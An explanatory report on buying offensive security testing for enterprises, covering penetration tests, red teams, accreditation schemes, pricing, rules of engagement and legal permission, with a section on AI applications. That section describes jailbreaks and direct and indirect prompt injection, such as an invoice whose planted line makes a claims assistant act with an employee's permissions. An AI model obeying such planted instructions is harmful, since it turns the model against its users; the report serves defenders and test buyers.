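# Offensive security and red teaming for large enterprises, and how the methods apply to AI systems

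## Penetration tests, red teams and AI red teaming: the basic terms

Offensive security means attacking an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Many large companies pay outside firms to do this, and some have their own teams. The work ranges from running a scanning program overnight to spending weeks inside a bank's network while the bank's security staff, who have not been told about the test, try to catch the testers. AI developers and companies that build products on their models have since borrowed the methods and the vocabulary, and "red teaming" now covers several jobs that have little in common.

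People used these terms loosely before applying them to AI. The Cyber Scheme, a UK body that examines security testers, drew up its *Red Team Definition* with industry. The document attributes the confusion to a lack of standard definitions and to a belief among buyers that red teaming is simply a better penetration test. *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026), from the specialist consultancy SpecterOps, similarly says that some vendors use "red team" to mean a penetration test and others use it to mean a compliance exercise. It helps to ignore the label and look at what a test is meant to find out.

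| Test | Question it answers | Do the defenders know? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Which known weaknesses do our machines have? | Yes |
| Penetration test | Which weaknesses can someone exploit within this scope, and where do they lead? | Usually |
| Red-team engagement | Could an attacker reach this objective, and would we notice and stop them? | Mostly not |
| Purple teaming | Which attack techniques do we miss, and how do we start catching them? | Yes, they take part |
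| Bug bounty | What can outsiders find that we have overlooked? | They know the offer is open |
| Continuous testing | What has changed since the last test? | Depends on the test |

### One company, six tests

An imaginary home insurer has 9,000 employees, a customer website, a claims database and a system that pays claims. A vulnerability scan uses a program to check the insurer's machines for known weaknesses, such as missing updates and default passwords. Under The Cyber Scheme's definition, a person may remove the false alarms, but nobody exploits the weaknesses. If the scan reported 4,000 items, including an outdated web server, the insurer would still not know whether an attacker could get from that server to the claims database.

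The insurer could find out with a penetration test. The testers agree a scope, here the website and the servers behind it, and try to break in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *CHECK penetration testing*, compares this to a health check that catches high blood pressure before it does harm. NIST, the US standards institute, adds in its glossary entry *penetration testing* that most such tests look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any one would alone. At the insurer, the testers get in through the old web server, find a password in a file there and use it to read the claims database. Testers call such a chain an attack path, and a scan that lists weaknesses one at a time will not show it. The Cyber Scheme also says that a seller who only runs automated tools and interprets the output has provided a vulnerability assessment, not a penetration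 test.

The insurer's security staff knew about that test, so it is weak evidence of whether they would have spotted a real intruder. A red-team engagement is a simulated attack towards an agreed objective, such as reaching the payments system, and the testers hide from the defenders. Only a control group, a few people at the client who manage the risks, knows about the engagement. SpecterOps distinguishes its red-team engagements from its penetration tests by whether the testers try to avoid detection. Both can start from assumed breach, meaning a foothold that the client grants inside the network, although buyers sometimes assume that a red team, unlike a penetration tester, must break in from outside. NIST's *red team exercise* likewise tests the organisation's security capability as well as its systems. Our insurer might learn that the team reached the payments system in nine days, and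 that an alert fired on day three but an analyst closed it as a false alarm.

That missed alert is a good reason for purple teaming, in which attackers (red, by convention) and defenders (blue) work openly together. The attackers run the technique the analyst missed. The analysts look for traces, adjust their detection rule and ask for another run. SpecterOps' *Services & Tradecraft* describes running several variations of each attack, because a rule that catches one version may miss another. According to Turner in *NCSC Shares Advice on How to Really Challenge Pen Testers*, the NCSC also recommends such exercises to help an organisation check that it has properly fixed what a test uncovered.

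A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report, under published rules about what they may test. The insurer pays for results instead of days of work, and many different people examine its website, but it gets no record of which parts nobody examined.

The insurer changes its website every week, so a report from March soon goes out of date. Continuous testing repeats checks as systems change. *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities* (2025), a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) based on interviews with 18 organisations, found that several saw the market moving towards continuous testing, though some uncertainty remained over whether the idea was new. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes an automated form in which software assesses security in real time. "Continuous" describes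 a schedule more than a method. A vendor can continuously run scans, run attack techniques or use human testers, and these options differ greatly in cost and in what they reveal.

### From war games to computers

The colours come from the military. Majumdar and colleagues trace them to *Kriegsspiel*, an early nineteenth-century Prussian war game with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, ran simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to as early as the 1960s.

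People were breaking into computers with permission well before the 1980s, when Majumdar and colleagues start the history for computers with the US National Security Agency. *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security* is Van Vleck's first-hand account of a project from about 1972 to 1974. Multics was a time-sharing system, a large computer that many people used at once, and its designers wanted access controls that nobody could bypass. A "tiger team" from the US Air Force and MITRE, a research organisation, looked for ways round them. It found an obsolete interface that handled its inputs wrongly, used that to alter the core of the operating system, and installed a tool that could read any file. At a meeting, the team then handed Van Vleck, one of the developers, a slip of paper with Van Vleck's own password on it. A modern tester would recognise both the methods and the dramatic debrief.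 Honeywell, the manufacturer, later built a check on such inputs into the hardware. Karger and Schell's *Thirty Years Later* reprints the Air Force's 1974 report on the work.

The military still uses the term "red teaming" more broadly. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026), it means structured challenge to an organisation's plans and assumptions, which need not involve breaking into anything. Majumdar and colleagues want AI testing to include some of this broader questioning, so that a red team would ask at the outset whether a product needs AI at all. Most people who sell red teaming to companies today use the term more narrowly, to mean a simulated attack.

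### Who sells the work

Specialist consultancies work almost entirely on offensive security. SpecterOps, which says it has more than 300 enterprise and government customers, sells penetration tests, red-team engagements and purple-team assessments, and helps clients set up their own teams. Large technology and advisory firms have testing arms that offer similar services alongside the firms' other business. IBM's testing arm, X-Force Red, tests AI in four areas, according to Owen-Jackson (2024): the model, the application, the underlying platform and the pipeline that builds and deploys models. PwC and Accenture took part in the DSIT interviews, as did two banks, Starling Bank and Grupo Santander.

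Crowdsourced platforms such as HackerOne connect companies with independent researchers and run bug bounties for them. Automated-testing vendors sell software that repeatedly imitates attack techniques inside the client's network with little human help. DSIT's interviewees were scornful of these products and described clients who had bought them and later stopped using them. Almost all of those interviewees run human red teams, which compete with these products. Their doubts about AI also date from early 2025. By late 2026, SpecterOps was advertising AI tools as a way for its own testers to find more in a single engagement.

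AI-testing specialists are the newest kind of provider. One example is HiddenLayer, which works on the security of AI models and the systems that use them. The categories overlap. A few people told DSIT's researchers about firms that win red-team contracts without having the staff, then subcontract the work to small specialists, so a client may not be able to tell from the contract who will do the testing.

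### How an AI application works

Most companies that need AI tested did not train a model. They built a product around someone else's. Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, writes from experience at SpecterOps that the product is usually some version of a chatbot, with a good deal of ordinary software behind it. Suppose our insurer builds a claims assistant. It has these parts:

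- The model takes in text and produces text. A separate company, the model provider, usually runs it.
- The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, which the application sends along with every conversation ("you help customers with home insurance claims").
- Retrieved documents are passages that the application looks up, in policy wordings or past emails for example, and adds to what the model reads.
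- Tools are functions the model can ask for, such as looking up a claim or sending an email.
- User accounts and their credentials determine whose data a tool can reach.

A customer logs in and asks whether a claim has gone through. The application finds relevant passages, combines them with the system prompt and the question, and sends everything to the model. The model can't open the claims database directly, so it writes a request for the lookup tool. Ordinary software carries out the request under some account's permissions and returns the result to the model, which writes the reply.

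Two things in that sequence matter for security. The first is which account the lookup tool runs under. If that account can read every claim, only the model's training prevents it from showing one customer another's file. Stephens, in *AI Red Teaming Explained by AI Red Teamers*, observes that breaking into such a system can be as easy as asking it for another person's date of birth. The second is that the model receives everything as one long text. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the system prompt priority, but nothing enforces that priority in the way that well-written database software keeps commands separate from data.

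### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and agents

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, explains that jailbreaks are plain-language instructions, so people can find them without access to a model's inner workings. For example, a customer who coaxes the claims assistant into writing hate speech has jailbroken it.

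Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types that text to the model. For example, a customer's message could override the system prompt and make the assistant look up claims it shouldn't. People use "jailbreak" and "direct prompt injection" loosely, and one message can be both. They are best distinguished by aim, as a jailbreak tries to get past the model's refusals and an injection tries to take control of the application.

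In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in data that the model reads. For example, a dishonest builder sends the insurer an invoice containing a line of text addressed to the model. When an unsuspecting claims employee asks the assistant to summarise the invoice, the model treats that line as an instruction. The builder never logs in, but the assistant acts with the employee's permissions, which are much wider than a customer's.

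The resulting damage depends on what the assistant can do. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps, so one bad instruction early on can affect every later step. Van Tuyl points to an incident involving Cline, an AI coding tool, in which indirect prompt injection overlapped with weaknesses in the software supply chain, the route by which code reaches the people who install it. Van Tuyl concludes that a system that reads untrusted content and can also act on it is vulnerable at the point where it moves from reading to acting. Van Tuyl also compares prompt injection to social engineering, the manipulation of people, because the attacker works through language and persuasion. As with people, the same approach may fail once and work the next time.

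### Three meanings of "AI red teaming"

People use the term "AI red teaming" for at least three different activities. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls the practice "fuzzy". Stephens ran a poll on the social network X to find out what people mean by the term, but the results did not settle the question.

In one kind of AI red teaming, testers probe a model for harmful behaviour. The best-known example took place at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. CSET describes challenges that ranged from getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem to making it reveal a fake credit card number. These challenges don't require breaking into a computer, and CSET reports that some experts consider them closer to stress testing than to red teaming in the security sense. *From Firewalls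 to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) notes that traditional red teams worry mainly about harm to organisations, whereas a model can harm its users or help someone harm third parties. The paper suggests bringing in psychologists or virologists when such risks are in scope.

Another activity is attacking an application that contains a model. This is what Van Tuyl usually means, and Stephens says that experts "all seem to agree" on it, but the evidence offered is a conversation with one practitioner. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, disagrees. It defines red teaming as probing AI systems for harmful capabilities and outputs as well as threats to infrastructure. For the insurer, though, most of the security questions concern the application, such as whether a customer could read someone else's claim through the assistant or whether an invoice could set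 off a payment. People still disagree about whether such work should count as a branch of ordinary cyber red teaming.

The remaining activity is using AI to attack ordinary systems, such as a payroll server that might contain no AI. SpecterOps's use of "AI red teaming" shows how easily the term could confuse a buyer. Van Tuyl, the firm's vice president of services, wrote in April 2026 that AI red teaming usually meant testing the full system around a model. But on the firm's services page, the section headed "AI red teaming" begins with simulating attackers who use AI, and much of the work Van Tuyl described appears under "AI security assessments". The term "AI red teaming" fits when an AI system is the target. When AI is only the attacker's tool, the job is still a penetration test or a red-team engagement, and calling it that avoids confusion.

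HiddenLayer's *Three Distinct Categories Of AI Red Teaming* (2024) divides the field differently. Its categories are attacks on deployed AI, evaluations of dangerous capabilities (such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon), and attempts to steal a leading developer's model weights, the numbers that encode what a model learned in training. The third is a conventional red-team engagement with an unusually valuable objective, and it doesn't apply to an insurer that rents its model, because the insurer doesn't hold the weights.

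*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* lists questions that help planners define an exercise, whatever it is called. They include what is being tested, what threat the testers are considering, which vulnerability they hope to find, and how much access they get to the model. For the claims assistant, the answers might be the whole application, a dishonest customer, access to other people's claims, and an ordinary customer login.

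## Choosing the kind of test and the firm

A company buying a test has to decide what it wants to find out, whether it could act on the answer, which test would provide it and which firm to hire. Many buyers start by choosing a product instead. In *What businesses need to know before buying*, Rowe reports the view of Nick Walker, a regional director at the security firm NetSPI, that organisations buy red teaming because it sounds urgent and impressive, long before they can use the findings.

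### The question and the company's readiness

A test should address a specific question that somebody needs answered, and "Are we secure?" is too vague. At the home insurer, the engineers who built the claims assistant need to know whether a customer could read someone else's claim through it. The head of monitoring needs to know whether anyone would notice an intruder on the way to the payments system. One test seldom answers both questions well, because the methods that suit one can interfere with testing the other. CSET's *AI red teaming design threat models and tools* gives the example of a bank, where testers need lockpicks to test the building's locks, but the lockpicks may make employees suspicious during a test of whether a stranger can talk their way in. If the testers' methods don't match the bank's priorities, the bank may come away with a false sense of security.

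Sometimes an outside body has already decided what question the test must answer, as when a financial regulator requires a test under a scheme such as the Bank of England's CBEST.

SpecterOps says a company may be ready for a red-team engagement if it has a mature programme for finding and fixing known weaknesses, has had penetration tests, and has dealt with the common, easily exploited problems. It should also have working detection and response. SpecterOps thinks a company still building these may learn more from a penetration test or a purple-team assessment.

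Suppose the insurer's monitoring team collects few logs and rarely looks at them. A red team would spend part of its time hiding from a team that was unlikely to notice it. After several weeks, the insurer would have a detailed account of one route to the payments system and confirmation that nobody noticed the attack, which it could have predicted. Penetration testers don't have to hide, so they could use those weeks to find more routes, and a purple team could use them to improve the monitoring. Walker describes a hypothetical mid-sized company that buys a red team exercise before its first proper penetration test, learns little it can act on, and a few months later pays for another simulation instead of fixing the flaws.

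SpecterOps and NetSPI both sell penetration tests as well as red teams, so neither loses a client by giving this advice. Neither offers figures on what companies at different stages learned. But the NCSC, which doesn't sell tests, gives similar advice. Chapman (2026), in *NCSC launches new CyAS scheme to bolster UK cyber resilience*, reports that the NCSC considers adversary simulation, its term for red teaming, particularly suitable for larger organisations and those in government or critical infrastructure, especially if they already have security controls and monitoring. SC Media UK's *NCSC launches guidance for cyber adversary simulation scheme* adds sound risk assessments to these existing measures.

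A company that is ready still has to choose where the attack begins. SpecterOps normally starts from assumed breach because breaking in, such as by deceptive email, can use up much of the engagement before anyone learns whether the defenders would catch an intruder. It will test the way in when that is the client's main concern. On a fixed budget, this leaves less time to test detection, but an insurer that worries mostly about its public website should still pay for the outside attack.

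### Two ways to test an AI application

Buyers of AI testing face a similar choice between covering the whole system and imitating an attacker. LevelBlue's *Two Approaches for Offensive Testing of AI Systems* describes two tests that the company's SpiderLabs team sells.

The first is an architecture-led penetration test, which starts from the system's design. The client's engineers show the testers how data enters the application, what the model reads and which tools it can use. The testers go through the components with STRIDE, a standard list of six kinds of threat: impersonation, tampering, denying one's actions, leaking information, denial of service and gaining extra privileges. They pick the cases that matter and try them. On the claims assistant, they would check whether the account behind the lookup tool could leak information, and whether a builder could tamper with the documents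 the assistant retrieves by planting text in them.

In a threat-led red-team assessment, the testers first use intelligence about the client's industry to choose a plausible attacker. They then agree on an objective and chain several steps together to reach it. For the insurer, the attacker might be the dishonest builder with the doctored invoice. The testers would try to get the assistant to alter a claim, then check whether the change led to a payment and whether anyone noticed.

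| | Architecture-led penetration test | Threat-led red-team assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Coverage of the system's components | Business impact, and a check on the defenders |
| Documents from the client | Architecture and data-flow diagrams, component lists, interface documentation, model and provider details, system prompts if available, definitions of tools and connectors | Objectives, a definition of the most sensitive data, scenarios of concern, intelligence about the sector |
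| Access and arrangements | Test accounts, a staging copy, sight of the logs, limits on testing in production | Test accounts, access to logs, approved attack paths, a cap on queries, ways to undo changes, emergency contacts, limits on what agents may do |
| Client staff involved | Application owners, AI engineers and security architects, mostly at the start | Those people plus security operations, incident response, risk staff and executives, at different stages |
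| What the client receives | Weaknesses listed by component, with fixes | An account of the attack, what the defenders caught and missed, and what to improve |

The second test requires more of the client. An insurer with good diagrams still isn't ready for it if it has no incident-response staff to spare or no way to reverse a false change to a claim.

LevelBlue recommends the architecture-led test for an application on its way into production, and the threat-led test for customer-facing features that could embarrass the company. A new assistant for customers fits both descriptions. For many organisations, LevelBlue recommends running the architecture-led test first, fixing what it finds, and running the threat-led test later. LevelBlue benefits from selling two tests, but its reasoning is sound. If the lookup tool can read every claim, a threat-led team may use that flaw early on, and the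 insurer will have paid for an elaborate exercise to find something a design review would have caught.

*How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work*, by the research and advisory company Forrester, recommends starting even earlier, by attacking prototypes. These tests won't give a full picture of the risk, but they can reveal serious flaws and help a security team argue for more funding. Forrester also warns that clients often leave infrastructure, software interfaces and build pipelines out of testing to save money, although attackers still target them.

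### What accreditation tells a buyer

Both firms and individuals can hold accreditations, and sales pages tend to mix the two. CREST, an international industry body, has member companies and certifies individuals. Dionach's *Adversary Simulation Services* advertises red teams led by a CREST Certified Simulated Attack Manager, with specialists who hold other CREST certificates. Those qualifications belong to individuals, who may be working for another client at the time of the test.

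The exams demand quite different things. For The Cyber Scheme's *CSRTM Assessment*, aspiring red-team managers prepare and give a presentation on a scenario, take a written exam with long answers, and are interviewed by specialists. The organisation warns that anyone who hasn't worked on a live red-team exercise is unlikely to pass. The certificate is therefore fairly good evidence of experience, though it can't show how the manager will perform on the next job.

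CREST membership is also separate from government approval. CREST reviews applications for one of the NCSC's incident-response schemes, but firms do not need to be members to apply. A listing in CREST's online marketplace is not a review of a firm's work either. For example, the description in the *NCC Group* entry reads like the firm's own account of its strengths.

CHECK is the NCSC's penetration testing scheme, aimed mainly at government and critical infrastructure. The NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard* covers the company, the testing method and report writing. According to the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer’s Guide* (2024), the agency assesses firms when they join and then samples their work at random through the year. It checks the testers' technical competence and whether the firm follows the NCSC's method. It also checks that every tester holds at least SC clearance, a level of UK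 government vetting, and that the firm has a Cyber Essentials Plus certificate for basic security.

The same guide sets out the limits of these checks. The financial check is a snapshot of creditworthiness, and a poor rating doesn't necessarily exclude a firm. Clients must check for themselves that clearances are valid. The NCSC tells buyers not to treat membership as a guarantee that using the firm carries no security risk. It hasn't assessed any member's ability to analyse specialist technology, so a buyer who needs that should verify the supplier's claims separately. This advice refers to industrial control systems, but someone buying a test of an AI agent would be wise to follow it too, since none of the checks cover AI.

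CHECK clients must also provide security documentation, allow a realistic amount of time and have business continuity plans in place. They must accept that the firm will send its report to the NCSC, unless the system is classified SECRET or above, in which case the client keeps the report and shows it to the NCSC on request. RUSI, a UK defence think tank, counts thousands of sensitive engagements a year under CHECK and concludes that its governance works, though this doesn't show how many weaknesses CHECK testers miss.

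Until 2026 the NCSC had no equivalent scheme for red teams. In its September 2026 post *Cyber Adversary Simulation (CyAS)*, the agency acknowledged that the quality of services on the market could vary significantly, and it published the documents for a new scheme, which launched on 11 November. ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Adversary Simulation Scheme Standards* (2026), an automated summary of those documents, lists standards for companies, technical work and report writing, and a competency framework for individuals. It also describes a rule that members may subcontract only to other members, which is directly relevant to the subcontracting that DSIT's interviewees described.

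Cyber Adversary Testing differs from threat-led penetration testing. In *NCSC Launches Cyber Adversary Testing to Help Build Resilience*, Muncaster (2026) quotes the NCSC as wanting testers to work towards agreed objectives with whatever tools suit, instead of relying on threat intelligence bought from a supplier or keeping to a documented list of techniques. Testers do their own reconnaissance and build the attack plan from it. Each engagement also includes a meeting beforehand, to cover the business impacts testers must avoid, and a clean-up afterwards (Shepherd, 2026, *NCSC puts critical infrastructure to the test with new assessment scheme*).

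The NCSC calls this first version a "Minimum Viable Product" and expects to refine it. For now, a firm's place on the list means the NCSC has assessed it against a published standard. The scheme is less than a month old, so nobody can yet say whether its members run better engagements than other firms.

### Prices

Few firms publish prices, but CyberCX quotes £1,450 to £1,750 per unit per day in *Adversary Simulation & Red/Purple Team Services*, its listing on the UK government's G-Cloud 14 purchasing framework, which opened in late 2024. If a unit is one consultant, 20 working days cost £29,000 to £35,000 for one person and £87,000 to £105,000 for a team of three.

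In 2025, Forrester told buyers to expect AI red teaming to cost between $25,000 for basic automated testing and $200,000 for an assessment of everything from the model to the infrastructure. The price varies with scope, scale and method, so a buyer comparing quotes should first check that they cover the same parts of the system.

### Questions to put to a supplier

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, wrote *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* to help buyers tell serious testing from "jailbreak-only" offers. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises the good and bad signs listed in the OWASP document. Several of the questions below come from that summary, and the rest follow from the problems already described.

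- What will this test leave unanswered? OWASP treats vague claims of complete coverage as a warning sign.
- Who will do the work, and does your firm employ them? Ask for names, and for the qualifications of those people.
- Which tests will you write for our system? Weak suppliers pass off a stock library of jailbreaks as their own work. Strong ones find problems that are new to the client.
- Will you test what the assistant does as well as what it writes? For an agent, the worst failures are in its tool calls.
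- Who checks a serious finding before we see it? OWASP expects a person to do this.
- Could we repeat the attack from your records? Models behave differently from one run to the next, so the supplier needs logs detailed enough to replay an attack with several steps.
- How do you calculate severity? A score that nobody can explain is no help in deciding what to fix.
- Where will our data go? The answer should cover how long the supplier keeps prompts and outputs, who can see them, and whether an outside model provider receives them.
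- May we see a sample report, with the client's details removed?

In *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), the testing firm usd objects to the OWASP guide's division of AI products into simple and advanced, because a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger real actions. It also finds too much emphasis on automated tools and too little on the websites, interfaces and permissions around the model. usd sells testing by human experts, so the complaint about tools is in its interest, but the complaint about permissions fits the claims assistant very well. usd adds that buyers in German-speaking countries would call most of what the guide describes a pentest, so a buyer there who asks for "AI red teaming" may need to say whether that means a pentest.

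### The insurer's £60,000

Suppose the insurer has £60,000, a weak monitoring team and a claims assistant that launches to customers in three months. The board has asked for a red team. At £1,600 a day, the middle of CyberCX's range, the money buys about 37 days of one person's time, assuming other kinds of testing cost the same.

The monitoring team isn't ready for a red-team engagement, and the assistant is new, so the insurer could divide the days like this:

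| Work | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture-led penetration test of the assistant | 15 | £24,000 |
| Penetration test of the internal network, from assumed breach | 8 | £12,800 |
| Purple-team exercise with the monitoring team | 10 | £16,000 |
| Retest after the fixes | 4 | £6,400 |
| Total | 37 | £59,200 |

The assistant comes first because it has a launch date. Its share is near the bottom of Forrester's range, so the test must cover only the retrieved documents, the tools, and the accounts those tools run under. The insurer can leave out general checks for rude answers or have its own staff try them. The network test then produces one or two attack paths, which the purple team uses as its script so that the analysts practise on routes that exist in their own network. The last four days are easy to cut, but the insurer should keep them. Andrew Costis of AttackIQ, which sells a product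 for this work, told Muncaster that teams must repeat an attack after a fix to check that the fix worked.

Giving the board its red team now could still be useful, because directors who won't pay for better monitoring might change their minds after reading how outsiders reached the payments system undetected. But the purple-team exercise can have much the same effect. If the analysts miss 16 of the first 20 techniques, the head of monitoring can show the board that result and has a list of things to fix. If the analysts catch most of them a year later, a red-team engagement becomes worth buying, and the testers can use the assistant as one way in.

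If the assistant could approve payments by itself, the insurer should move testing days from the network to the assistant, or delay the launch. If an outside company does the monitoring, it has to join the purple-team exercise, but its contract may not require that.

### Signs of a bad purchase

Suppose the insurer instead chooses a supplier that offers a "full red team" of three people for four weeks at £15,000. That is 60 person-days of work, but at CyberCX's rates the sum pays for only nine or ten. The supplier may be unusually cheap, but more probably software will do most of the work. Other clues are that the proposal sets the price by the number of internet addresses and names no objective, and that nobody asks who will be in the control group or whom to call if something breaks.

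The insurer's report is a 300-page list of outdated software in order of severity. A red-team client should instead get what SpecterOps describes: a narrative of how the attackers moved through the network and what tools they used, a timeline with timestamps, the traces that defenders can search for, and the root causes behind the findings. The insurer can check the report in an afternoon by asking its analysts to match the timeline against their own logs. If there is no timeline, or the logs show one burst of traffic from a single address overnight, the insurer has bought a vulnerability scan. If defenders stop a red team on day four, before it reaches its objective, the test can still be worth the money, but the team should be able to account for all four days.

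LevelBlue warns of two weak patterns in AI testing. One is checklist testing, in which the supplier runs through known categories of attack without learning how the application works. The insurer would get a pass rate on hundreds of standard prompts but learn nothing about the lookup tool's account. The other is the stunt, a clever jailbreak that looks impressive in a screenshot but shows no real risk and gives the engineers nothing to fix.

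Clients can best prevent these problems by specifying the report's contents in the contract before signing. A client who discovers them too late has more recourse with a CHECK firm than with an unaccredited one, because the NCSC accepts client feedback at any time and can read the report itself.

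## Agreeing objectives, scope and permission

Before testing starts, the client and the testing firm usually sign several documents. A master agreement covers general terms such as liability, and a statement of work sets the tasks, dates and price. The rules of engagement set out what testers may do, to which targets and when, and who can stop the test. The *Rules of Engagement Template* from RMA Security, a small testing firm, makes the rules subordinate to the other two documents, so a client that negotiates a strict clause in the rules should check that the master agreement doesn't contradict it. Testers who will enter buildings also carry a letter of authorisation to show anyone who stops them.

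### Turning a worry into an objective

The home insurer's finance director worries that "hackers could get at the money". Before anyone can test that, the control group and the testers have to agree where the attacker starts, what the attacker must achieve and what will count as proof. They might agree that the testers will start from an ordinary claims handler's laptop, then try to create a payment to an account the testers control and get it to the final approval screen before the security team removes them from the network. The testers stop at that screen so that no money moves, but the director still learns whether a thief could have moved it.

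SpecterOps builds its red-team engagements around objectives of this kind, typically access to sensitive data, critical systems or important accounts. It reasons that a team with an objective answers a question the business cares about instead of collecting as many issues as it can.

Writing the objective before the list of systems also makes the insurer less likely to leave out a route that a real attacker would use. Suppose the insurer starts with the list and includes only the payments servers. The servers are well protected, so the testers fail and the finance director is reassured. A real thief would ring the IT helpdesk, persuade someone to reset a finance manager's password and log in normally, but the helpdesk wasn't on the list. If the insurer had started with the objective, it would have asked which systems and people an attack might pass through.

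Objectives narrow a test, because a team that reaches the payments system in three days by one route has little reason to look for others. An architecture-led test of a new application therefore starts from a list of components. An objective-led team eventually needs a list too, because it has to know whose computers it may attack.

### The rules of engagement, clause by clause

The scope lists the systems the testers may attack and those they must leave alone. The NCSC expects CHECK clients to provide documents including a network diagram and any current vulnerability assessment. Clients must also say which critical systems need special handling. The insurer might exclude the phone line that customers ring after a fire, because an outage there could hurt someone. A real attacker won't respect that exclusion, so the insurer should record the reason for it and review the exclusion before the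 next test.

The next clause covers techniques. An example in Reaper's *Documentation and Contracts*, a set of anonymous notes for testers, limits scanning to ten requests per second per target. It also requires separate written permission for denial-of-service testing, which tries to overwhelm a system. Broad phrases such as "social engineering" cause trouble because they could mean an email with a fake login page or a call to a junior employee's home about a sick relative. The insurer could allow the email and forbid any story about health, family or redundancy.

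Reaper's example also restricts testing to weekdays between 9 am and 5 pm. This suits a penetration test, since the people who can restart a broken server are at work, but it's a poor fit for a red team because an intruder can attack on a Saturday night, when few analysts are watching. If the insurer allows testing at night, it needs someone on call who can repair what the testers break.

Each side also names a contact. The NCSC requires CHECK clients to identify staff whom the lead tester can reach throughout the engagement, and the lead tester must be reachable too. It is worth phoning these contacts before the test, including at night if the testers will work then.

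Testers who get into the claims database will see records of real people's burglaries, fires and injuries. They can prove access by recording how many records they could open and keeping one screenshot with the details blacked out, so they don't need to copy the database. RMA Security keeps its evidence on encrypted drives that only the engagement lead can open, and deletes it 12 months after delivering the report, or sooner if the client asks. The insurer should probably ask for earlier deletion, because the evidence includes instructions for breaking into its network.

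Stop conditions define when the testers must halt. Pentest Notes' *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, another anonymous guide, includes a "kill switch" procedure for events such as a production system going down. Other sensible triggers are harm to a customer and signs that a real intruder is already inside. Any one member of the control group should be able to stop the test at any hour, but it makes sense to require two members to restart it.

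Finally, the control group needs a way to tell the test from a real attack, because staff who know a test is under way can too easily assume that anything odd is part of it. The testers log each action's time, source address and account. If an analyst reports a suspicious login, a member of the control group privately asks the lead tester whether it was theirs. If it matches the log, the control group says nothing and the analyst carries on investigating. If it doesn't, the control group stops the test and treats the login as a real intrusion. They should also treat it as real if the lead tester doesn't answer.

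After the test, CHECK clients must verify, as far as they can, that the testers have left nothing behind. This is easier if the rules require the testers to record the accounts and files they create.

### Who can give permission

Without permission, much of a tester's work would be a crime. Under the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, access to a program or data is unauthorised if the person has no right to control that access and no consent from someone who does. The maximum sentence is two years for knowingly gaining unauthorised access, and ten for an unauthorised act done with intent to impair a computer or with recklessness about impairing one. A tester who ignores a ban on denial-of-service testing may therefore be committing a crime as well as breaching a contract.

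Both offences require the person to know that the access or act was unauthorised. A signed document, unlike an informal phone call, is good evidence of what the client agreed to and what the tester believed.

The main provision of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, covers people who knowingly access a computer "without authorization or exceeding authorized access". The second half matters to testers because permission to attack a website doesn't extend to the payroll server beside it. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. But defendants can't enforce that policy in court, as disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) points out.

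The UK may soon add a legal defence for security companies. The Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action* (2026), published on 9 December, promises one so that they can test organisations' defences "without fear of prosecution". KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026) reports that the government has not yet published the bill and that its plan doesn't specify who would qualify. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, an earlier proposal covered only scanning of internet-facing systems and would have required researchers to stop as soon as they found a weakness. Only about 300 people held the necessary accreditation. A defence like that wouldn't cover a red team inside the insurer's network, which would still need the insurer's consent.

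Consent has to come from someone with authority over the system being tested. The insurer's chief technology officer can sign for the claims database, but probably not for a payroll system that another company runs or for the cloud host's computers. The insurer's contracts with those companies may already allow testing, but if they don't, it has to ask them for permission.

### The Iowa courthouse

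Two testers went to jail in 2019 because of a dispute over who could give permission for their work. Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn worked for Coalfire Labs, which the Iowa Judicial Branch had hired to test the security of the state's courts. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the client authorised physical tests at five sites and specifically asked for covert entry after hours. The rules of engagement allowed lock-picking if it did no significant damage, according to Briefly's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*. At one site a state trooper came across the pair, checked their authorisation and let them continue.

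On 11 September the two testers set off an alarm at the Dallas County Courthouse and waited for the police. Six officers checked their papers and told them they were free to go. Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and had them arrested. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that Leonard maintained that the sheriff controls the courthouse and that nobody else can authorise such a test. The testers spent about 20 hours in jail before being released on $100,000 bail. They were charged with burglary and possessing burglary tools, and faced up to seven years in prison. They say that the magistrate who dealt with them the next morning didn't know the state had hired them, and that she later attested she would probably have released them if she had known.

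Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and eventually dropped them. The testers sued the county and the sheriff in 2021 (Business Record, *Arrested security testers sue Dallas County, sheriff*, 2021). They settled for $600,000 on 21 January 2026, according to their lawyer, Diaz, in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026).

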